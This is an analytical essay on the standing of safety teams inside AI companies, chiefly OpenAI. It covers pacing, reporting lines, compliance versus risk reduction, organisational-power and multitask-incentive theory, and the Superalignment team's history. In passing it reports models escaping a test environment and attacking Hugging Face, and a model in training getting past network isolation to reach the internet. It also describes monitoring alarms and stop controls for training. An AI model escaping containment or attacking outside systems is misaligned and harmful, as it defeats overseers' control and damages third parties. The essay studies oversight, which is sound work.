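# Safety teams inside AI companies: their standing when frontier research slows, and compliance versus risk reduction

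## How AI companies organise safety work, and how its standing can be observed

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ people to find, reduce or report the harm those models could do. Their teams have many names, which change often, so here *safety function* refers to all of these people. They work alongside a *research unit*, which trains new and more capable models, and a *product unit*, which turns existing models into services and sells them.

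In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed part of the research on its most capable models after some of its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A slowdown like this raises the question of whether safety teams gain influence while researchers wait, or lose it along with everyone else whose work depends on new models. An older concern, which also applies when research has not slowed, is that safety staff may end up working towards what they can show, such as a report filed on time, instead of making harm less likely.

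### What the units do, and what they compete for

A company usually sets out its safety work in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In the first version of its framework, in 2023, OpenAI made a team called Preparedness responsible for research, evaluation, monitoring and forecasting, with regular reports to an advisory group. (An evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a well-defended network.) Preparedness also had to coordinate with the Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research teams. Because several teams shared the work from the start, its size could not be judged from any one of them.

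All three units need computing power and skilled staff, and both are scarce. A chip running a safety check cannot train a model or answer a customer at the same time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. The units also compete for staff, because an engineer who can write a hard test of hacking skill can also write a training task that teaches it.

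The units also compete for time before a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company's more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, and to check those tests from time to time with slower studies, such as expert attempts to break a model or trials in a biology laboratory. The units compete over who makes the final decision too, which is easiest to see by following one model through the company.

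### The path of a model

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Research begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. Safety staff have had the least formal control over this stage. In 2023 a joint OpenAI and Microsoft board approved releases of models above a certain capability. OpenAI explained at the time that the board covered deployment but not earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given size. OpenAI's 2025 framework also starts from deployment. The company selects an unfinished model for review only if its forecasts suggest that development itself could pose a severe risk.

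The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for completing them. Models at this stage run code and use tools, so they can do damage before release. By August 2026 OpenAI required automated monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for its stronger models. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November post, describes a central control that can cut off further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order.

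The model then goes into internal use. Employees can connect it to the internet, Slack (the company's chat system), code and internal infrastructure, which increases the damage it could do. At this stage, safety staff test *alignment* (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitor what it does. Under the 2025 framework, a system that acts on its own needs testing if it is a substantial advance in capability, even if it never leaves the company.

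OpenAI's procedure is most formal before a release. Staff run the automated tests and compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and the company needs safeguards while still developing it. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose other conditions. OpenAI informs the public through a *system card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

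The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision. They may decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. Company leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision and has a Safety and Security Committee to oversee such matters, but OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee gets its briefings on safety evaluations from company leadership. Safety staff therefore only advise on large decisions. Their firmest power to stop anything is over much lower-level decisions, in the half hour after an alarm, and they share it with the research unit.

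Other developers have comparable policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared policies across companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features include conditions for halting development, timetables for evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight. METR also stresses that each policy is different, so OpenAI's procedure for who decides cannot be assumed to apply across the industry.

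### Three forms of pacing

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing or pausing the training, internal use or release of the most capable models. Which units it affects depends on which of these stages the company slows or pauses.

A pause in training affects the research unit first. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Security and safety staff had urgent work during those weeks because OpenAI was hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. The product unit could keep selling existing models. A broader halt can also interrupt the work of safety staff, which includes evaluation. In September, according to IT之家, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network isolation and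 reached the internet.

When an AI company delays internal use of a model, everyone who would have worked with it loses a tool, and safety researchers also lose a model they need to study. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, so these researchers temporarily had priority for computing.

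When a company withholds a model from release, the product unit loses something to sell, but researchers can keep training and employees may keep using the model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does little about harm that starts inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, so keeping them from customers would not have stopped them.

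### Five signs of standing

*Standing* is a unit's power inside the company. Outsiders cannot measure it directly, but they can look at five indicators, all of which can be misleading: the unit's reporting line, staff and budget, share of computing power, access to information, and authority to stop a decision.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became VP of Research and Safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired, Chen's reason was that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both effects can occur together. A safety researcher who sits in the planning meetings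 may get a dangerous training task dropped before anyone builds it, but may also find it hard to tell her own boss that the finished model cannot ship. An organisation chart doesn't show which effect is larger. Judging that would require records of cases in which safety staff objected and of what happened next.

Headcount is an imperfect measure of a safety team's standing, because a company can raise it by relabelling researchers or hold it steady while the work changes. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes how the Preparedness team's duties passed to senior staff in several existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff before and after would have shown no difference, although in TNW's view no single team still had a complete view of the risks. Budgets have the same weakness, since a larger budget may pay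 for report-writing rather than research.

Figures for computing power need even more care. OpenAI has given two figures of about 20% that measure different things. When it announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its compute to the team's work, though a pledge may not be kept. In 2026 it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. This second figure describes ongoing use, but it doesn't show what share of the company's compute the safety function controls, because it covers only the monitored activity and would be the same if a research manager ran the monitoring.

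Safety staff need the same access to information as OpenAI's first *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the engineers responsible. But people can get less access than is formally listed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for the assessors, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Access to a monitoring system is also useful only for the activity it covers. OpenAI says that before the summer of 2026 it did not monitor all the training and inference runs in which models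 used tools.

The power to stop work is the most direct sign of a safety team's standing, and the hardest to interpret from outside. If safety staff never use a veto, they may be too timid to try, or colleagues may be fixing problems early to avoid one. When a company does stop or slow work, someone other than the safety staff may have made the decision. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, and TNW notes that the company had not said who decided this. It might have been a safety team, the security staff, or a chief executive worried about another scandal.

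Companies could settle some of this by publishing staff numbers and computing use for each unit, but few such figures exist. Much of the evidence therefore comes from leaked memos, departures and press reports. People who resign over safety have more reason to speak publicly than colleagues who are content, so departures probably make matters look worse than they are. Press reports can also be disputed. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, but OpenAI told TNW that it had not. Both accounts say that senior people in existing teams now hold the responsibilities, but they disagree on whether that still amounts to a team.

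### Compliance and risk reduction

A safety team with high standing may still use its influence on paperwork. *Compliance* means being able to show that one followed a written rule, whether set by law or by the company. *Risk reduction* means actually making harm less likely or smaller, whether or not anyone can show it.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It uses a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for its own approach to the gravest risks, including where that approach goes beyond the law. The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

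Compliance and risk reduction coincided in the pause on Astra's internal use. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed development because its framework required it to, and a model that could hack well-defended systems had fewer chances to do so while the weaker environments were not in use. However, the framework's 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so whether a slowdown was enough depends on when the company specified those safeguards.

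Compliance and risk reduction can differ. The legal document requires OpenAI to determine every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, though it may skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Staff can meet this duty on time for years without making any model safer. An engineer who talks a colleague out of a risky experiment reduces risk but creates no compliance record. Organisation researchers use the term *decoupling* for a gap between formal rules and daily practice, or between practice and its intended result.

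Stricter rules might narrow the gap. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. Without such a standard, staff can complete a report on weak evidence and still satisfy the rule. A *safety case* is more demanding because it requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, though it treats full safety cases as something to work towards. These first guidelines cover only RL training, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

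## Why departments gain power, and why measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Departments at the same level of an organisation can differ greatly in how often they get their way. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) attributes this to the division of labour. Earlier work had mostly studied the power of individuals over their subordinates. The paper defines a *contingency* as something one department needs that another department's work affects. In this theory, the more contingencies a department controls, the more power it has.

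A department gets this control from three things combined. It copes with uncertainty, so colleagues can plan as if there were none. Nobody else can easily do its work. Its work is also central, in that many other activities depend on it or would soon stop without it. KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, a management reference page, reproduces the 1971 example of an engineering department that has power because it quickly repairs breakdowns that interrupt several lines of work. If the factory could get an outside repair firm within the hour, the engineers would lose some of that power, even if the machines broke down just as often.

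In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson traced the idea to a footnote about Michel Crozier, who had suggested that power goes to whoever can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson's team tested it in small breweries and then in packaging factories, where every firm had the same simple departments, which made them easy to compare. He reports clear results, though he attributes the popularity of the team's paper to its expressing "the intuitively obvious" in a usable way. Later support is weaker. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version, in which how much the usual sources of power matter depends on a department's control over what others need.

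In a 1974 study, Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer examined the sources of departmental power at the University of Illinois. They defined power as a department's ability to move decisions closer to what it wanted, and asked the heads of 29 departments to rate every department's power, including their own, on an eight-point scale. To check the ratings, they also counted each department's seats on university committees. The measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62 between the ratings and seats on the university's research board.

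They then compared power with what each department brought to the university. A department's rated power had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of its staff paid from restricted funds, such as outside grants and contracts, 0.62 with its number of graduate students, and only 0.14 with its undergraduate teaching. Yet the same department heads ranked undergraduates as more important to the university than outside grants.

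In a companion paper, Pfeffer and Salancik studied how departments' power affected their budgets over thirteen years. More powerful departments received a larger share, even after allowing for workload, national rank and number of staff, and their resources followed changes in workload less closely. All of this evidence comes from one university, and a correlation doesn't show which factor caused the other. A department may gain power by winning grants, or it may win grants because it already had the power to claim the best staff and laboratories.

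Pfeffer argued in 1977 that power is most likely to influence how people divide a resource when the resource is scarce and important, and when they have discretion and decide in private. Compute at an AI company meets all of these conditions.

### Who stands to gain when research pauses

The theory leads to different predictions for a pause, depending on which problem the company most needs someone to solve.

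If executives will not restart training until they believe it is safe, everyone else's work depends on that confidence, and the safety team gains standing if no other unit can supply it. Safety staff who discover a danger but have no remedy add to the company's uncertainty, and the power may go to the security engineers who can rebuild the test environment. Executives may also find a substitute for the safety team, such as monitoring software that a research manager can run, or an outside assessor whom the public trusts more. Once training restarts, the company depends less on whoever got it restarted, so a lasting gain would show up as a larger share of computing power, or a new right to stop work, that the safety team kept after the pause. The early access to secure environments that OpenAI gave its safety researchers in August 2026 could reflect only a short-lived gain.

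The product unit gains power if the company's main problem is money. An AI company has to pay for its chips and staff whether or not it is training a new model, so a delay makes it rely on revenue from existing models for longer. The Illinois result favours this prediction, since the departments that brought in outside money had the power there. If the prediction is right, a company would move computing power from training to serving customers during a pause, and product managers would have more say over which safeguards customers have to accept. The product unit's advantage would shrink if a competitor released a better model, because customers would then want something that only the research unit could provide.

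The research unit has the most obvious reason to lose standing, because the company has paused the unit's main output. But when a model has behaved dangerously, the people who trained it may be the only ones who can change its behaviour. They would be hard to replace, and they would be handling the company's main uncertainty, even though their own work created it.

Research could also keep its rank through habit. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, argue that established forms of power, such as formal authority and centralised control, tend to obscure the demands of an organisation's environment. A research unit that built a company's reputation may keep its seat in every important meeting long after the company's main problem has changed. Outsiders could tell habit from real dependence by looking at what researchers do during a pause. Researchers the company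 depends on to repair its models should be busy with repairs. If they instead keep their budget and computing power while much of their work is on hold, habit is the better explanation.

The length of a pause also matters. Pfeffer and Salancik measured power over thirteen years, whereas OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in summer 2026 lasted two weeks. Budgets and staff numbers hardly have time to change that quickly, so any effect should appear first in smaller things, such as who gets the next free block of chips and whose objection delays a restart.

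### Two tasks, one of them measured

A safety team that gains standing by making executives confident has a reason to keep building that confidence. Executives get it from things they can see, such as a finished report, but the work that reduces risk most may leave little to see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

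Their model has an employer and a worker who divides her effort between tasks. In their leading example she is a teacher. Her employer can test whether pupils have learned basic skills but cannot measure whether they have learned to think. Call her effort on the measurable task t₁ and her effort on the unmeasurable one t₂. The employer sees only a test result, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ₁². The employer pays her a wage of α₁x + β, so β is her fixed pay and α₁ is the reward for each unit of measured performance. Her effort has a private cost to her of C(t₁, t₂), and she dislikes unpredictable pay to a degree r. The employer gets a benefit of B(t₁, t₂) from both kinds of effort. When the worker does some of each task, the best reward for the measured one is:

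α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how effort on one task changes the burden of doing more of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for her time or energy, and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

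The worker earns nothing extra for the unmeasured task, so she does it only until doing more becomes a burden. If the tasks compete, more effort on the measured task makes her reach that point sooner. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort she drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The formula's numerator is the benefit of one more unit of measured work, minus the benefit lost because she does less unmeasured work. The denominator makes the reward smaller when the measure is noisy, when she dislikes risk, or when her effort responds only weakly to pay.

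Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of reporting is worth 0.2 to a company and a unit of unmeasured safety work is worth 1. If each unit of reporting displaces 0.1 units of the other work, the top line is 0.1 and a small reward for reporting makes sense. If it displaces 0.5 units, the top line is −0.3, and the company would do better to discourage reporting. A penalty may not be practical, because staff can often lower their measured output without losing anything, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward in such cases can be zero. Measuring the reports more accurately doesn't help, because the error term appears only in the bottom line, so the company would have to find a way to measure the other work.

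Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for tasks that draw on a single pool of attention. If the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus would push effort on the unmeasured task to zero. The proof assumes that people enjoy working up to a limit, so they will do some work without a bonus, and that within this limit they are willing to follow the employer's priorities. This assumption may fit safety researchers better than the building contractors Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind, since many safety researchers chose the job because they worry about harm from AI.

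The evidence given for the model is about pay, mostly in sales and fast food. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents on commission, when they found individual sales hard to measure. McDonald's and Burger King gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus, while franchise holders kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Neither example involves safety staff, whose rewards are more likely to be promotion, praise and protection from blame than commission. The model applies to them only to the extent that they respond to such rewards as salespeople respond to money.

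Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also suggests two remedies other than changing the reward. First, an employer can encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that firms rely on such constraints when performance is hard to assess. A pause in releases could have this effect without anyone planning it, because engineers give up less by working on safety when there is no launch to work on. Second, an employer can split the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easiest to measure and another does the rest. An AI company could have a separate compliance team write its legal reports so that the engineers don't have to. But the report writers would then know less about the systems they described, which is a serious drawback if the report is meant to show whether the safeguards work.

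### An invented safety team

In an example with invented numbers, a safety team has 100 staff-weeks to spend. A week of reporting earns the team 1 unit of visible credit and cuts expected harm by 0.2 units. A week of containment work, which makes it harder for a model to escape its test environment or do damage if it escapes, earns 0.3 units of credit and cuts expected harm by 1 unit.

| The team's aim and constraint | Weeks of reporting | Weeks of containment | Visible credit | Harm cut |
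|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credit | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Most risk reduction | 0 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Most risk reduction, with 40 weeks of reporting required | 40 | 60 | 58 | 68 |
| Most credit, but each week of reporting needs a week of containment | 50 | 50 | 65 | 60 |

The team that wants the most credit spends all its time on reports and cuts harm by 20, while the team that wants the most risk reduction cuts harm by 100 but shows its managers less than a third as much output. If managers base next year's budget on the output they see, the less effective team will grow.

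In this setting, a rule that requires 40 weeks of reporting lowers the conscientious team's result from 100 to 68, because each required week replaces a week of containment and lowers risk reduction by 0.8 units. The rule doesn't affect the credit-seeking team, which was already reporting for 100 weeks. A company could change that team's behavior by raising the credit for containment. If a week of containment earned more than 1 unit of credit, the team would switch all its time to it. A real team would change more gradually, since its first weeks of reporting probably matter more than its last.

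The result also changes if nobody can write the report without doing the containment work. Suppose each week of reporting has to describe a week of new tests and repairs. A team that wants credit can then spend at most 50 weeks on reports and must spend the other 50 on containment. It cuts harm by 60 instead of 20, even though its motives haven't changed. If each week of reporting required three weeks of containment, the team would spend 25 weeks on reports and 75 on containment, and would cut harm by 80.

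The two tasks have become complements, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that rewarding the measured task is more worthwhile when this is so. But this depends on somebody checking the reports. If a reader can't tell a report based on new tests from one that reuses last quarter's text, the team can go back to spending 100 weeks on writing, and its effect falls to 20 again.

### How rules and results come apart

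The invented team always follows its reporting rule, but people in many organisations don't follow theirs. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation might keep a formal rule or office that has little to do with its daily work. Governments, professions and the public come to expect certain departments and procedures, and an organisation that has them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work. In one of the paper's examples, organisations added safety programmes as public concern about safety grew and the safety profession developed.

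These formal structures often fit the work badly. An organisation that enforced every rule and measured every result would only create a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore *decouple* their formal structure from their work. They keep the structure, let staff sort out the work informally, and avoid looking closely at results. Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection continues, but becomes ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud, since people who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

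Meyer and Rowan illustrate their theory with examples but do not measure how common decoupling is. They expect less of it where outsiders can easily judge the output, because efficiency then tends to decide which organisations succeed. In an AI company, research is easier to judge than safety work. A research unit can test a new model on a set of mathematics problems and have a score within hours, and a customer can check whether the model writes working code. Nobody gets a comparable score for harm that did not happen. Decoupling should therefore be more common in the safety function than in the research unit of the same company.

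In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule and doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the rule, but this does little to achieve its purpose. If OpenAI's staff skipped the six-monthly review of the company's safety report, that would be policy–practice decoupling, while doing every review on time without making any model safer would be means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell thought that pressure for transparency and audits was making means–ends decoupling more common, because an organisation that expects an inspection can't ignore its own rules. The credit-seeking team in the invented example is a mild case of means–ends decoupling, with 100 weeks of honest reporting but little reduction in harm.

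An inspector can find policy–practice decoupling by comparing the rule with the records. Means–ends decoupling is harder to find because the records are complete, so the inspector needs a separate way to estimate the harm avoided.

The law can also adapt to what companies already do. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left it unclear how to comply. Many wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. These were visible signs of respect for the law. Some changed how employers treated people, but others had little effect. Edelman called this problem *symbolic compliance*. She found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

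AI safety law gives companies a similar opportunity. California's law requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. If regulators come to treat a detailed framework as proof of careful practice, the companies will have set their own standard. Regulators can instead ask for evidence that a safeguard works, but they need staff who can judge that evidence, whereas almost anyone can check that a document exists.

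In 2019, Drew Rae and David Provan examined the daily work of safety professionals. They distinguished *safety work*, which is activity done in the name of safety, from the *safety of work*, which is how well people are protected from harm while the organisation does its job. Some safety work changes physical conditions, like fitting a guard to a machine. Other safety work shows outsiders that the organisation is safe, administers its internal rules, or maintains a shared belief that safety matters. An organisation may need all of these to keep its licence or its employees' trust, so safety work can continue for years without good evidence that it prevents injuries.

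Reporting is hard to dismiss as waste, because a report that reassures a regulator may keep the company in business, and a safety meeting that changes nothing today may make an employee more willing to raise an alarm next month. Rae and Provan's distinction between safety work and the safety of work is most useful when a company treats the amount of safety work as a measure of its safety. More evaluations, longer reports and a bigger safety team are signs of more safety work. The safety of work includes whether a model is less likely to escape its test environment, and someone has to investigate that separately.

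### How a rule can strengthen a weak team

There is also an argument that reporting rules help safety teams, despite the burdens described so far. Without a rule to rely on, a researcher who thinks a model needs three more weeks of testing has to persuade executives who can see the launch date, the waiting customers and a competitor's announcement. She has only uncertain evidence to set against their revenue forecast. Even if she is right every time, she may lose most of these arguments, and colleagues may eventually stop inviting her to the meetings where they discuss launches.

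If the law forbids a release without a completed safety report, a safety lead no longer needs to convince anyone that the danger is large. She can say that the report is unfinished, and executives who go ahead anyway take on a legal risk that their own lawyers will warn them about. She can also speak up more easily without seeming disloyal, because refusing to sign an incomplete report is part of her job. Bank risk officers and corporate privacy officers have worked under such rules for much longer than AI safety staff.

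Hickson and colleagues' theory supports this argument. A legal duty makes the whole company uncertain whether it may release its product, and every unit that depends on the release now depends on whoever can resolve that uncertainty. If only the safety team can produce an acceptable report, the rule makes the team both central and hard to replace. Meyer and Rowan's work also suggests that an office outsiders expect to see attracts resources and is harder to close. A safety team that began as a ceremony may then be able to fund engineers who do useful work.

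The invented example assumed that the team controlled all 100 of its weeks. Suppose instead that the team is weak, and managers regularly take 60 of those weeks for help with launches. The team spends the remaining 40 weeks on containment, which cuts harm by 40 units. Now suppose a rule requires 40 weeks of reporting before any launch, and managers respond by leaving the whole team alone until it has finished. The team spends 40 weeks on reports and 60 on containment, and cuts harm by 68 units. This is 28 units more than it achieved without the rule, whereas the same rule made a strong team's total 32 units lower. With these numbers, the rule helps any team that would otherwise lose more than 32 weeks to other work.

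But the gain depends on the rule protecting containment work as well as reporting. If managers leave the team only the 40 weeks it needs for reporting, harm falls by just 8, and the team would have reduced harm more without the rule. However, the calculation leaves out any harm the team prevents by stopping a dangerous launch, and one justified refusal could reduce harm more than a year of either kind of work.

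Whether staff can refuse depends on what the rule requires and who can change it. A rule that sets only a deadline gives them little basis for refusing, because a poor report delivered on time satisfies it. It may even weaken them, since a manager can answer any further worry by pointing to the finished report. A rule that requires evidence that a particular safeguard works lets them withhold approval until the evidence exists. Executives can rewrite a company's own framework when it becomes inconvenient, or decide that an exception applies, but they can't do that with a statute. If they can reassign the sign-off to a more agreeable colleague, the safety team loses most of the power the rule gave it.

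## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to August 2026

OpenAI's best-known promise to its safety staff was about computing power, and was made in a blog post that was not legally binding. People who knew the team's work later told Fortune that the company had not kept the promise. In the three years after making it, OpenAI closed three safety teams, put the remaining ones under its research leadership, and became involved in a public dispute over whether it had closed a fourth.

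### Superalignment and its 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, set up to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and they set a four-year deadline. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then run it on a vast scale, so they needed computing power as much as people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised that, over four years, it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence.

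This wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at 20% of what the company had in July 2023, so the promised share of its total compute would shrink as it bought more chips. If the total grew fivefold, the share would fall to 4%. OpenAI also promised the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team. It called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, and it could have counted their work towards the 20%. It gave no schedule for providing the compute over the four years.

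*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but the sources said the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

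One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team lasted only ten months, and at an even 5% a year it would have received a little over 4% in that time. A total well below 20% therefore doesn't prove on its own that OpenAI broke its promise. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that meant to reach 20% would probably have granted some extra requests from a team so far below it.

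The team's access to chips also seems to have depended on Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. In November 2023 he voted as a board member to dismiss Altman. Altman soon returned, while Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute got worse after this, and that nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue for its share. Another said that the shortage had existed from the start. Hickson and colleagues' theory that a department gains power when others depend on it is compatible with both accounts. Superalignment was preparing for systems that OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade, so no launch had to wait for its results, and its influence came mainly from Sutskever.

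Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat" to products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members within the company.

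Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. Kahn describes their approach as emphasizing tests of models in development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. That gave safety staff a different way to influence the company, because a company can more easily postpone research on a distant danger than skip tests that its own policy requires before a launch.

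Other safety researchers left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people were "individually giving up", though some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo made his estimate from outside the company, and it excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing models.

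Until spring 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who did could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Public complaints from before May 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how safety staff felt.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

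OpenAI next closed an advisory team under Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness. He told executives and the board what he thought the company needed to do before it built AGI. He resigned in October 2024, and his farewell message announced that OpenAI would move his team's members to other teams. *End of an Era*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, includes the full message.

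Brundage said he expected to have more impact outside OpenAI, where he could publish freely. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable, but found OpenAI's too tight. He also felt he had already told the executives and the board much of what he had to say. These reasons explain why he left, but not why OpenAI ended the team instead of finding it a new leader. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and some projects went to a Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building.

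He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He added that whether the developers were on track to be ready in time was a different question. If he was right about the leaders' views, OpenAI dissolved its readiness team while its leaders agreed that the company wasn't ready.

Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. Altman had announced it in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the seven members to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Achiam told Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The mission the team promoted had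 no end date, unlike a project that ends when its research is finished. Any of Brundage's projects that were still running there had to move for the second time.

Neither team seems to have had a task that a launch depended on, so OpenAI could dissolve them without delaying a product. Preparedness did have such a task, because the company's safety framework requires someone to test its most capable models before release.

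### Who ran Preparedness

The Preparedness team changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 and became what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team.

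OpenAI then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which rotated its leadership in one-year terms. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and, according to a spokesperson, was handling all decisions about which safeguards were necessary. A former employee complained that safety procedures had been so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

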